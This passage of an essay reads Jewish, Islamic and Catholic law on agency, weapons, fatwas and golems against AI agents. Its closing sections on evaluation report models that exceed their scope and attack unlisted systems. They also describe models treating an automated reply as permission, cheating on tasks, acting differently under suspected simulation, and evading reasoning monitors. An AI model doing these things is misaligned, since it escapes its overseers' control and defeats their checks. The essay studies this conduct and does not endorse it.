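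A second reply is that religious law does not simply count deaths. In an early rabbinic text, besiegers threaten to kill everyone in a group unless it hands over one person for execution. The group must refuse unless the besiegers have named a particular person, so a rule can outweigh the number of lives at stake. The precedent does not fit this case very well, however, because an army that chooses a more careful weapon is not handing anyone over.

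A better reply is that an army can often have both the machine's accuracy and a human decision. Suppose soldiers deciding alone would kill ten civilians by mistake in a month, and a machine choosing among the same targets would kill two. If every strike needs both the machine's clearance and a soldier's approval, civilians die only when both are wrong, so at most two die. Arkin's idea of a check on soldiers requires only a machine that can stop an attack, not one that can start an attack by itself.

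The double check takes time, and some dangerous enemies will escape. These drawbacks are tolerable in a planned attack, but the delay may be fatal when missiles are already in the air. The duty to use the machine is therefore strongest in urgent defence, where Nevins would let a system attack incoming missiles and some Muslim writers would also relax their objection.

Even if a weapon never hit anyone whom the law of war protects, never used more force than necessary, and could act alone without mistakes, somebody would still have to answer for starting the war and switching on the weapon. But a commander could accept that responsibility beforehand. Similarly, an owner who has been warned that his ox gores answers for damage he did not choose. Requiring someone to answer for the weapon therefore sets a condition on its use but does not forbid it.

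The concern about context disappears because, by assumption, the weapon assesses every situation correctly. It is less clear whether the concern about mercy does too. Designers could program the weapon to spare anyone who is running away, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened recruit. The enemy soldier Orwell spared would live either way. With the weapon, nobody would have been free to kill him and decided against it, though that difference might not matter to him.

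Only the argument that victims are owed a human decision still holds fully, because it never depended on results. It is also the hardest to prove to someone who does not already accept it. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away makes no decision about the individuals it kills, so by the same argument much of ordinary warfare seems wrong too. Leo partly accepts this consequence, writing that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face "lowers the moral threshold of conflict".

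### Fatwas and rabbinic rulings

Muslim authorities use AI to answer questions but do not accept it as a mufti. Dubai's department of religious affairs launched an automated service in 2019 for common questions about prayer. A robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca answers pilgrims' routine questions and can connect them by video to a scholar. In Qom, the centre of Shia learning in Iran, Mohammad Ghotbi, the head of a technology organisation, said in 2023 that AI could help a senior cleric reach a fatwa in five hours instead of 50 days but could not replace him. Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, held an international conference on muftis and AI in August 2025. Its Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, also regards AI as an aid to the mufti, not a substitute.

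Classical rules support barring AI from serving as a mufti. The thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi required a mufti to be a trustworthy Muslim with sound judgement and to be mukallaf, bound by religious duty. Hanafi law does not require a commercial agent to be mukallaf. If the Doha jurists are right that AI cannot be mukallaf, it almost certainly cannot be a mufti, though it is less clear whether it can act as an agent to buy a laptop.

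The requirement that a human scholar give religious rulings protects the person who asks. According to a saying of Muhammad, if someone receives a fatwa given without knowledge, the sin falls on the person who gave it. Under a comparable rule in Jewish law, a person who sins by relying on a mistaken ruling of the high court is exempt from bringing an offering. A chatbot cannot take the blame for a person who follows a ruling it invented, and his failure to ask a scholar may count against him.

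A scholar's answer may also depend on who is asking. A man once asked Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad and an early authority on the Qur'an, whether a murderer could repent. Ibn Abbas said no. This surprised his students, because he had always taught that a murderer could. He explained that the man looked angry and seemed to be planning a murder, and they found that he was right. In a similar Jewish story, a woman asked the nineteenth-century rabbi Yosef Dov Soloveitchik whether she could use milk instead of wine for the four cups at the Passover meal. He gave her money for wine and meat. Jewish law forbids eating meat with milk, so he had realised that she could not be planning to serve meat.

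These stories give a good reason to distrust a chatbot that answers only the literal question. But current models can sometimes notice that a question about milk is really about poverty, and a busy rabbi may miss it. As with weapons, the argument from context weakens as machines improve.

The Talmud describes people who resemble a chatbot in some respects. Before books were common, reciters memorised huge quantities of legal teaching and repeated it on request. The rabbis said that reciters who ruled directly from what they had memorised "destroy the world", and Rashi explains that they did not understand the reasons behind the teachings. But the twelfth-century Spanish rabbi Joseph ibn Migash preferred a man who knew little Talmud and followed the published rulings of recognised authorities over one who overestimated his learning and reasoned from the Talmud himself. By his standard, a chatbot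 that accurately reported the rulings of the *Shulchan Aruch* might be safer than an overconfident amateur, and much safer than a chatbot that made up its own answer.

Research differs from authority for the same reason. If software finds a forgotten responsum, the rabbi can read it, decide whether it fits the case and issue a ruling in his own name. Twelver Shia Muslims may likewise learn the rulings of a marja' from his published manual if they are confident that the text is correct. Software that quotes the manual accurately serves a similar purpose, and the authority stays with the marja'. But if the software combines two of his rulings to answer a question he never considered, neither he nor anyone else has ruled on that question.

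The Talmud tells of a dispute between Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues over whether an oven could become ritually impure. A voice from heaven announced that Rabbi Eliezer was right, but Rabbi Yehoshua replied that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the law followed the majority. God had given the rabbis the task of deciding the law, so even an infallible source could not overrule them. The precedent is not entirely secure, since another Talmudic passage uses a heavenly voice to explain why the law follows the school of Hillel. Still, the story shows that being correct does not confer authority in Jewish law, so even a chatbot that was never wrong would not have it.

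### Confession, baptism and prayer

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an organisation of lay Catholics in California, released a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared on screen as a priest. It told users that it was a real priest, offered one of them absolution, and told someone that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade. Within days the organisation removed the character's clerical title and collar.

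The advice about Gatorade was an error that better software would not make, since Catholic baptism requires water. But the chatbot's absolution would have been void however well it was worded, because under canon 965 only a priest can administer the sacrament of penance. Catholics believe that the priest acts in the person of Christ, and that his absolution is valid even if he is a poor listener or a sinner.

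Baptism is a clearer example, because the Church requires so little of the minister. In an emergency anyone may baptise, even someone who is not a Christian, provided they intend to do what the Church does. A nurse with no religious belief can therefore validly baptise a dying baby. A robot cannot, even if it pours the water and says the words perfectly, because on the Catholic account of the person it intends nothing.

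Pastoral care that is not sacramental leaves more room for machines. Software can suggest a Bible passage to a grieving widow or remind a priest to visit her. Nevins divides the work similarly for Jewish ritual and acts of kindness. A robot may bring a prayer shawl to someone who cannot get out of bed, but the person obligated to pray must do the praying. A machine may also help with visiting the sick and comforting mourners, as long as a person begins and completes the act. Under this test, software may remind the priest to visit the widow but may not send her an automatic condolence message that he never reads.

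### Approving hundreds of decisions an hour

Each of these rules requires a person to decide, but an organisation can satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. An operator who approves 300 strikes an hour has 12 seconds for each. The Jerusalem Post concludes that a soldier supervising 50 or 100 drones is in the loop without really deciding. In air defence, nobody can consider every interception if an enemy fires hundreds of missiles at once, even though a stray missile can endanger a passenger aircraft.

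An operator also needs independent information to judge what a system reports. Agenzia Fides' *Artificial intelligence as a weapon of war*, from the Vatican's missionary news agency, warns that AI may become the only source of information for lethal decisions. A soldier whose only information about a target comes from the system can check that the screen looks normal, but not whether the system is right. The Soviet officer in 1983 could look beyond the warning system for evidence from radar, and he took the time to do so.

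The rabbis set rules to keep judges from convicting too readily. A court trying a capital case could acquit on the same day but had to wait until the next day to convict, so that the judges could spend the night looking for an argument in the defendant's favour. The Talmud adds that if every judge votes to convict, the court must acquit, because judges who all agree at once will no longer look for anything in his defence.

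By analogy, an operator who has approved all 5,000 proposed strikes is suspect, even though the system might have been right each time. His commander could test him by adding false targets to the list during exercises and seeing whether he rejects them. If he approves them, he is not really making the decisions, even though he is in the loop.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an argument, drawing on Leo's encyclical, that people must have time to exercise judgement. Under this argument, soldiers are morally responsible for their lethal decisions even though they are imperfect and sometimes tired, scared or angry. Acting on it would mean proposing fewer strikes or employing more people to consider them, and either would reduce the speed for which an army bought the system.

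Approving a whole class of targets at once is reasonable for incoming missiles, because the commander can understand in advance what he is authorising and no human being is the target. It is much less reasonable for "armed men in this district", since that class may include a farmer with a shotgun or a soldier trying to surrender. Under Nevins's ruling, the commander in that case would have handed the machine the choice he was supposed to make.

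The same applies to a mufti who uses software to draft his answers. The fatwa is his if he spends five hours on a draft, checking its sources and rewriting the conclusion, but if he signs 300 drafts an hour, believers are following the software under his name. He would still be to blame for its mistakes, so the person who asked has some protection. But nobody has considered that person's circumstances, and having them considered is one reason to ask a mufti instead of looking up the rule.

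## Limits on making powerful artificial servants

The rules discussed so far concern the use of machines that already exist. The law of agency offers developers little guidance on whether to build a machine in the first place. Jewish writers came closest to this question in stories about the golem, a human figure made of earth and brought to life with holy names. More recently, Muslim and Catholic writers have proposed limits on building AI.

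### The man Rava made

The oldest of these stories is a few lines long and appears in a discussion of magic in tractate Sanhedrin 65b. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, infers from a verse in Isaiah that righteous people could create a world, because only sin separates human beings from God. Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Rabbi Zeira realises that a colleague must have made the man, and tells the man to return to his dust.

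Nobody in the Talmud criticises Rava for making an artificial man. On the same page, two other rabbis study the laws of creation every Friday, make a calf and eat it. Two pages later, Abaye cites their making of the calf as an act the law permits outright, unlike sorcery. The story of Rava therefore contains no ban on making an artificial man.

It also gives no reason for destroying one, so later readers proposed their own. The *Bahir*, a twelfth-century mystical work, connects speech with the soul and suggests that the man would have answered if sin had not limited his maker. Conversation would be a poor test for a soul today, because chatbots answer fluently and few rabbis would conclude that they have souls.

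### A tenth man for prayers

Some Jewish prayers require a quorum of ten, which traditionally means ten men. Zvi Ashkenazi, a leading rabbi who died in 1718, asked in responsum 93 whether a man like the one Rava created could count as the tenth. He had a family reason to ask, since Polish Jews believed that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made a golem in the sixteenth century.

Ashkenazi first gave an argument for counting an artificial man in a quorum. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, and the rabbis describe the deeds of the righteous as their offspring, so a being made by a righteous Jew might count as a Jew. But Rabbi Zeira destroyed the man Rava had made. Ashkenazi did not think this was murder, because he read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human being who formed inside another human being. He assumed, however, that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed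 a man who was useful, as one who could complete a quorum would have been, so he concluded that such a man does not count.

The inference is weak, since Rabbi Zeira may already have had ten men. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, found the question easier because he thought a golem lacked understanding, and he compared it to an animal in human shape. If a future machine understood what people told it, Emden's objection would no longer apply, but on Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis, destroying the machine would still not be murder, because nobody had given birth to it.

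### The golem of Chelm

Emden recorded the family story in his autobiography in the mid-eighteenth century. Elijah's golem kept growing, and Elijah feared it would destroy the world. He tore the holy name from its forehead and it crumbled to dust, but it scarred his face first.

The story gives a reason for unmaking a servant, though it is not a legal ruling. Elijah acted because of what the golem might do; it had not yet harmed anyone. Other versions differ. An anonymous Polish kabbalist, writing at about the same time as Emden, reports that the golem worked hard for a long time and that Elijah removed the name "for a certain reason". In a letter of 1674, the Christian writer Christoph Arnold describes a household servant with the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Erasing the first letter would leave the word for "dead". By the time its maker wanted to erase the letter, he could no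 longer reach it, so he told the golem to take off his boots. When it bent down, he erased the letter, and the falling clay crushed him.

The more famous golem of Prague is a later addition. In the legend, Judah Loew, the city's rabbi in the late sixteenth century, makes a golem to protect the Jews from attack and removes the holy name every Friday so it can rest on the Sabbath. Loew never mentioned a golem in his own writings. German-speaking Jewish writers popularised the tale in the 1830s and 1840s. In 1909 Yudel Rosenberg published a version that he presented as an eyewitness account, but scholars generally regard it as a hoax. A developer who cites the Prague golem as ancient Jewish wisdom about technology therefore relies mostly on modern fiction.

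### Wiener's warning about literal obedience

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he called the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. He was particularly worried about machines that learn, and he discussed a program that had learned to beat its designer at draughts.

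Most of Wiener's argument depends on other tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener expected automation to carry out instructions just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory under its rules and ignore everything else its owner values, including his own side's survival. He also suspected that people would use machines to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions, much as a firing squad includes a blank cartridge so that no soldier can be sure he fired a fatal shot.

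The comparison with literal magic works best for training. Suppose a developer rewards a shopping agent, over thousands of practice purchases, for paying as little as possible. If using a stranger's discount lowers the price, the training encourages it because the reward depends only on price, even though the developer never wanted the agent to do that.

It works less well for the finished model, which often fills in what its user left out. A user who asks for a used laptop does not have to say that he wants an uncracked screen. The agent in the Sabbath example went beyond its literal instructions when it ordered a missing charger, and such an agent can also go wrong by guessing too freely.

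Elijah also knew which word gave his golem life. Developers do not write a model's behaviour word by word, and there is no single letter they can erase to stop it. They can withdraw a model that runs only on their own servers, but not one they have published, because other people will have copies. AbuTaleb and colleagues are more confident about control. They reject comparisons of AI to a small child or a trained dog, because developers can constrain it with guardrails, checks on its output and human approval. Yet they accept that a model's creators cannot fully explain its responses. Developers can constrain a model they do not fully understand, but they have less reason to trust that the constraints will hold.

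Arnold's version of the Chelm story fits this problem better than the tales of literal magic. The golem obeys its last order perfectly, and its maker dies because he waited until it was too big to switch off safely. A developer could apply this lesson by testing, before making a system more powerful, whether he can shut it down.

### Stewardship in Islam

Muslim writers often discuss technology in terms of khilafa, the idea that human beings are God's stewards or deputies on earth. In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a khalifa on earth. They ask whether he will choose someone who spreads corruption and sheds blood, and he answers that he knows what they do not. "Khalifa" can mean a successor or a deputy, and classical commentators disagreed about which was meant. Modern writers mostly understand the role as a trust for which people must answer to God. In another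 verse (33:72), the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse to carry a trust, and human beings accept it.

If people are themselves deputies, someone who builds an autonomous agent resembles a wakil who appoints another agent, which the Ottoman code forbids without the principal's permission. By analogy, a Muslim could argue that people may give machines some of a steward's work but may not transfer the trust itself. This comparison is theological and would not settle a legal case.

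AbuTaleb and colleagues apply khilafa (stewardship) to engineers, who answer to God for technical decisions that affect other people, and to the energy that AI consumes. They put the electricity for one text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds. But the number of prompts and the energy used in training keep total demand high, and they think stewardship can sometimes require people to abstain. Khilafa gives developers a reason for restraint, but they need another method to decide when to stop.

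### Weighing benefits against harms

AbuTaleb and colleagues propose fiqh al-muwazanat, the jurisprudence of balancing. Jurists use it to choose between two benefits or two harms, or to decide whether to accept a benefit that comes with a harm. The model for this last decision is a Qur'anic verse that says wine and gambling have some benefit but their sin is greater. The method does not apply to anything that Islamic law clearly prohibits.

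A jurist who uses the method has to meet five conditions:

1. Judge the case by the purposes of the law, such as protecting life and intellect, and by its maxims.
2. Establish which legal category the technology really belongs to.
3. Understand how it works and the circumstances in which people will use it.
4. Consider its long-term consequences, including worse practices to which it might lead.
5. Set priorities according to how many people it affects, how severe and certain the effects are, and whether there are alternatives.

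The five conditions are a modern arrangement of classical principles. The paper also warns people without legal training not to use the method by themselves.

A maxim of Islamic law gives preventing harm priority over gaining benefit. AbuTaleb and colleagues take this to mean that people should forgo a system that improves education if it risks exposing children to harmful material. Classical jurists did not always apply the maxim so strictly. The thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam cited the Quran's verse on wine, but he allowed people to accept a harm when the benefit clearly outweighed it.

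AbuTaleb and colleagues test the method on fatwas. They conclude that AI may find texts for scholars and teach settled rules but may not issue fatwas by itself, partly because they class easier access to guidance as an improvement to religious life rather than a necessity. They acknowledge, however, that many Muslims in minority communities have no scholar nearby, so without a machine's answer they may get none. Another jurist could class access to guidance as a necessity for them and accept more risk.

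### A prescription agent

Imagine a rural clinic with one doctor. Each year 40 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure fall seriously ill because nobody renewed their prescriptions in time. A developer offers to build an agent that reads patients' records and renews prescriptions without asking anyone. Trials suggest that it would prevent 30 of the 40 cases but cause five new ones by renewing drugs the doctor would have stopped, leaving 15 cases a year.

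Two jurists might agree that an AI agent meets the broad conditions of the fiqh academy's Resolution 258 and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

| Condition | A jurist who permits it | A jurist who restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and maxims | Both options involve harm, so choose the smaller | The clinic must not cause five illnesses in order to prevent others |
| Legal category | The agent repeats the doctor's existing order | Deciding whether to continue a drug is practising medicine |
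| Circumstances | The trials are the best evidence available | The trial patients may have been healthier, and an update could change the agent |
| Consequences | The doctor gains time for difficult cases | The doctor stops reading the records, and the ministry never sends a second doctor |
| Priorities | Patients need help this year | The agent could prepare renewals for the doctor to approve |

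It is unclear which side the maxim about preventing harm supports. The first jurist regards a lapsed prescription as a harm that the clinic should prevent, while the second regards the agent's help as a benefit and the five new illnesses as the harm. Classical law gives the second view some support, since jurists usually treat causing an injury as worse than failing to prevent one.

They might find it easier to agree on a compromise in which the agent drafts renewals and the doctor approves them. If the clinic has 30 renewals a day and the doctor needs a minute to check each, approval takes half an hour. If he can spare the time, both jurists should prefer this arrangement, because it would keep most of the benefit and remove some of the risk. If he cannot, the second jurist has to explain why 40 patients should continue to fall ill. Much of their disagreement is then about whether the doctor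 has the time, which they can ask him.

### Leo XIV on disarming AI

When Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, he said that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed", according to Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*. He wanted language strong enough to awaken consciences. He had heard troubling accounts not only of autonomous weapons but also of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people health care, work or security.

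Pope Leo also wants AI companies to compete less fiercely. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* quotes his call for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". At the launch, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that commercial pressures can conflict with doing the right thing at every leading AI company, including his own. Disarmament is a reasonable comparison, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival. AI companies and governments would have to act together, unlike Elijah of Chelm, who could end the danger from his golem by removing a word from its forehead.

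By September 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, pointed out that Pope Leo had raised the idea long before. President Trump, however, had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax. On 28 September reporters flying home with Leo from France asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. Leo replied that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people needed to sit down and talk about them, according to AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. He added that he was not panicking, and OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) quotes him as "relatively optimistic" that people can keep AI from destroying humanity.

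On 30 October the pope told AI researchers at the Vatican that people already know the principles and that the most urgent task is to find international institutions that can apply them. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports that he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms. According to Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026), he acknowledged that some unease about AI is legitimate and said that people were not yet doing enough. The Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* reports that he also repeated his call to disarm AI and urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

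These statements support slower development under public control, not a general halt. Leo did not name a capability at which developers should stop, or a test they would have to pass before starting again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was blunter at the same meeting, saying that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admitted that success could well kill everyone, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The newspaper also quotes a passage of the encyclical in which Leo says he offers no final opinion on many specific questions and encourages experts to debate them. A Catholic engineer could therefore share his aims but disagree with him about how fast AI development should proceed.

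### Religious reasons to build

Believers also have strong reasons to build. In a Jewish story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva says human works are, and shows him loaves of bread beside ears of grain. Pope Leo told Catholic technologists in November 2025 that innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation", according to Letters from Leo.

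Healing is a stronger reason because it can be a duty. The *Shulchan Aruch* calls healing a commandment and compares a physician who withholds treatment to someone who sheds blood. Muhammad taught that God has sent a cure for every disease, and Muslim jurists commonly hold that a community must have enough doctors. Christians have founded hospitals in imitation of Jesus, who healed the sick.

These duties are a moral reason not to delay safer machines. Nevins notes that driver error causes 90 per cent of the more than 30,000 road deaths in the United States each year, or at least 27,000 deaths. If self-driving cars prevented a tenth of those, each year of unnecessary delay would mean 2,700 avoidable deaths. Nevins's colleague Yoni Brafman argued that safer autonomous weapons might be mandatory, and he meant the argument to apply to civilian machines too.

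The argument supports building a safer car or the clinic's prescription agent. It gives less support to building the most powerful general agent possible, since most patients do not need one. Developers can answer that specialised tools increasingly depend on general models, so the two are hard to separate. But they would still need to show that a less powerful or more closely supervised system could not provide the same treatment.

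The golem stories can support both sides of this dispute. Ashkenazi assumed that Rabbi Zeira would have spared a useful creature, which makes usefulness a reason to keep one. But Elijah destroyed the golem of Chelm, which had been useful for years, when he became afraid of losing control of it.

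## What these frameworks add to the technical evaluation of AI agents

Developers and government institutes can test an AI agent and count how often it exceeds its mandate, whereas Elijah of Chelm had to judge by eye when his golem had become dangerous. Religious rules about messengers, oxen and fires suggest further things to count, though they do not make the counting more accurate. They also bear on questions that remain after testing, such as who has to pay for damage.

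### Testing whether an agent keeps to its mandate

An agent may act differently each time it runs, so an evaluator runs it many times in a simulation like the shop with the stranger's password and reports how often it breaks a limit.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published capability test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had told them to take control, so the result shows their skill but not whether they would stop at a limit.

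AISI had published a test in September of whether models stay within set limits. In its simulations, models could tamper with software outside the scope of a security test and so reach the people who relied on that software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on unlisted systems.

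These percentages reflect both willingness and skill, since a weaker model might try an attack and fail. AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

AISI also counts attempts to cheat, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

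*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI, however, found that Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be right, because everyday coding offers fewer opportunities for an attack than a simulation designed around one. An agent's record in coding, like the record of an ox that has gored only other oxen, is weak evidence of how it will behave in a different setting, such as shopping.

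AISI also observed that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under the Ottoman civil code, similar words let an agent appoint a helper but give him no rights over a stranger's property. An evaluator could apply the same standard and credit an agent for seeking permission only if it asks someone who can grant it.

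### Credentials that record who authorised what

A shop often cannot tell whom an AI agent represents or how much it may spend. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital tokens, which build on the systems people already use to log in to websites. One identifies the user. Another identifies the agent and can list its known limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and records what the agent may do. This token also has an expiry date or a way for the shop to check whether the user has withdrawn permission, and it can point to a log of the agent's actions.

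Such a token would have helped everyone in variant A, because the seller could have read the $800 limit before accepting $950. It would also disclose in every sale that the agent is buying for someone else, which is Maimonides's condition for letting the principal cancel.

The limits on an agent are difficult to write down. Most users would prefer to state them in ordinary language, but South and colleagues do not think a model can reliably enforce a phrase such as "sensitive data", which means different things in different settings. An outsider might also trick the model into ignoring it. They suggest that a model translate the user's words into a fixed list of files, accounts and websites, which the user checks and conventional software enforces. They leave the question of how accurately models would translate to later work. Such a list can keep an agent out of a stranger's account, but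 it cannot easily express an instruction such as "don't buy anything that looks stolen".

A signed token proves that the user authorised something, but not that they had the right to authorise it. If a user signed a token allowing their agent to log in as a stranger, the permission would be invalid even though the signature was genuine.

### Limits on sub-delegation

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets out a theory of agents that act for someone without waiting for each command. It is a work of definitions and reports no experiments. When one party delegates to another, a rule that Ferreira calls authority containment applies:

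$$\mathcal{B}^{\phi}_{j,t} \subseteq \mathcal{B}^{\text{delegated}}_{i \to j,t}$$

Here *i* is the party that delegates, *j* is the party that receives the task, and *t* is the time. The left side is the set of actions that *j*'s own rules permit, and the right side is the set of actions that *i* has granted to *j*. The symbol between them means that every action in the first set must also be in the second.

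Suppose that in variant B the first agent may spend $800 but tells the second that it may spend $1,000, and the second pays $950. The payment satisfies the formula, because $950 is within the grant. Ferreira needs a further rule to exclude it. An agent may do only what every party with a binding limit allows:

$$\mathcal{B}^{\text{allowed}}_{t} = \bigcap_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t} \mathcal{B}^{\phi_p}_{t}$$

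The parties *p* include the user as well as the first agent. An action is allowed only if it is within every party's limits, so the lower limit of $800 applies. The same rule covers variant C, because the account owner is also a party and never agreed to give the agent access.

Ferreira's rules allow sub-delegation unless the principal forbids it, whereas the Ottoman code forbids it by default. The default matters because few people who ask an agent to order a laptop will think to say whether it may use helpers.

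South and colleagues describe how agents could pass a user's limits to one another. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for some figures and includes the user's restrictions. The accounting agent sends back its interpretation, such as permission to read two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it before work begins. An evaluator could check whether a limit given to the first agent in a chain of five reaches the last one intact. The evaluator could also cancel the mandate halfway through and count how many agents keep working. This second test is worth trying because, under the Ottoman code, dismissing the first agent does not dismiss the second.

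### Religious rules as questions for evaluators

Several rules from earlier sections correspond to questions that could be used to test an AI agent. This is an interpretation, and most of the people who made the rules had no such tests in mind.

| Rule or argument | Question for an evaluator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rav Sama's test of whether an agent can refuse | Does it refuse wrongful orders? | Already tested |
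| The forewarned ox | Does an old failure recur, and does the record raise the owner's liability? | Recurrence is already tested; liability is not a property of the model |
| Rav Hisda's duty to watch the elephant | Does someone watch an agent that cannot bear duties, from start to finish? | Testable but rarely tested |
| Leo XIV on retracing decisions | Can an outsider reconstruct what happened and who authorised it? | Testable but rarely tested |
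| The lawful purpose required by Resolution 258 | Is the purpose lawful? | Not a property of the model |
| Elden on delegated judgement | What happens to the judgement of people who delegate? | Not a property of the model |

### Refusals and repeated failures

Developers already test whether agents refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gives its agents requests for help with fraud or planning violence, and assesses what they do as well as what they write. It reports that Astra handles these requests more safely than Sol. It also checks whether models refuse harmless requests, since an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the first test.

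These tests cover only wrongs that an agent is asked to commit. In AISI's simulations nobody asked for an attack on outside software, and in variant C nobody asked the agent to use a stranger's account. Evaluators should report refusals and unprompted violations separately, because a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Jewish law similarly separates the agent sent to steal from the child with the fire.

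Developers also test for failures they have seen before. OpenAI tests new models against methods people used to bypass earlier models' safeguards. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%. At those rates, about two in 1,000 attacks would succeed, compared with about 38 before.

Help Net Security reports that AISI considers past incidents valuable for designing tests but insufficient, because evaluators must also find failures that no earlier model has shown. The ox rule has the same weakness, since it makes owners careful mainly about the kind of goring that has already happened.

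### Watching and reconstructing

OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses software tools. For internal work, the monitors alert people who can stop a task. This is roughly what Rav Hisda required of someone who sends food by elephant. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

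A test of oversight should therefore include the people as well as the monitor. An evaluator could arrange for an agent to break a limit at an unannounced time, then measure how long someone takes to notice, how much the agent does in the meantime and whether it stops when ordered to. Professional testers need such drills too. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October AISI described the changes it had made to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

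To test whether people can reconstruct an agent's decision, an evaluator could give the logs of a finished task to someone who was not involved and ask them to establish who set the task, what limits applied, what information the agent had and where it first departed from its instructions. The evaluator needs to know the right answers in advance. Ferreira points out that a principal sees only a record of an agent's behaviour, and that this record may not match the agent's actual state, so a log could be misleading even if it is clear and looks complete.

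Few developers seem to run either kind of drill, or at least few publish the results, which fits the general lack of disclosure the AI Agent Index found.

### Purposes, people and weights

A test cannot establish that an agent's purpose is lawful. The skills that AISI measured in December would be as useful to a hospital checking its own network as to a thief attacking it. An evaluator can find out whether a model refuses an obviously criminal request, but most unlawful purposes are not obvious from the request. Resolution 258 also uses "lawful" in the sense of Islamic law, so an agent that finds its user the cheapest interest-bearing loan may comply with national law and still fail the condition.

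Evaluators can measure how delegating affects people, but only by studying those people. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users receive so many requests for approval that they grant them without proper review. This is narrower than Elden's claim that people who delegate their judgement gradually lose it. To investigate his claim, a company could have half its buyers approve an agent's proposals for six months while the other half chose suppliers themselves. It could then give both groups the same proposals, some of them bad, and compare how many bad ones each group caught. The result would depend partly on how busy the buyers were, so it would not measure the model alone.

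Test scores also depend on value judgements about how serious each violation is. Ferreira proposes a formula that starts with a score for how fully a system has the features its kind of agency requires, and reduces it for violations:

$$S_{\text{aligned}} = S_{\text{cap}} \cdot e^{-\beta \sum_t \text{sev}(b_t)}$$

$S_{\text{cap}}$ is the starting score, and $\text{sev}(b_t)$ is the severity of a violation at time *t*, from 0 to 1. β determines how strictly the evaluator penalizes violations. If an agent starts with 0.9, β is 1 and the agent commits one violation of severity 0.5, its score falls to about 0.55. A second such violation reduces it to about 0.33. If the agent breaks a limit the evaluator marked as inviolable, its score falls to zero.

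Ferreira deliberately leaves evaluators to choose β and the severities, and religious rules can inform those choices. An evaluator who accepts Nevins's ruling on weapons would treat the ban on killing without human authorisation as inviolable, but would take only a little off an agent's score for overspending by $10. Another evaluator could choose different weights without making a technical mistake.

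### Would ordinary law supply the same rules?

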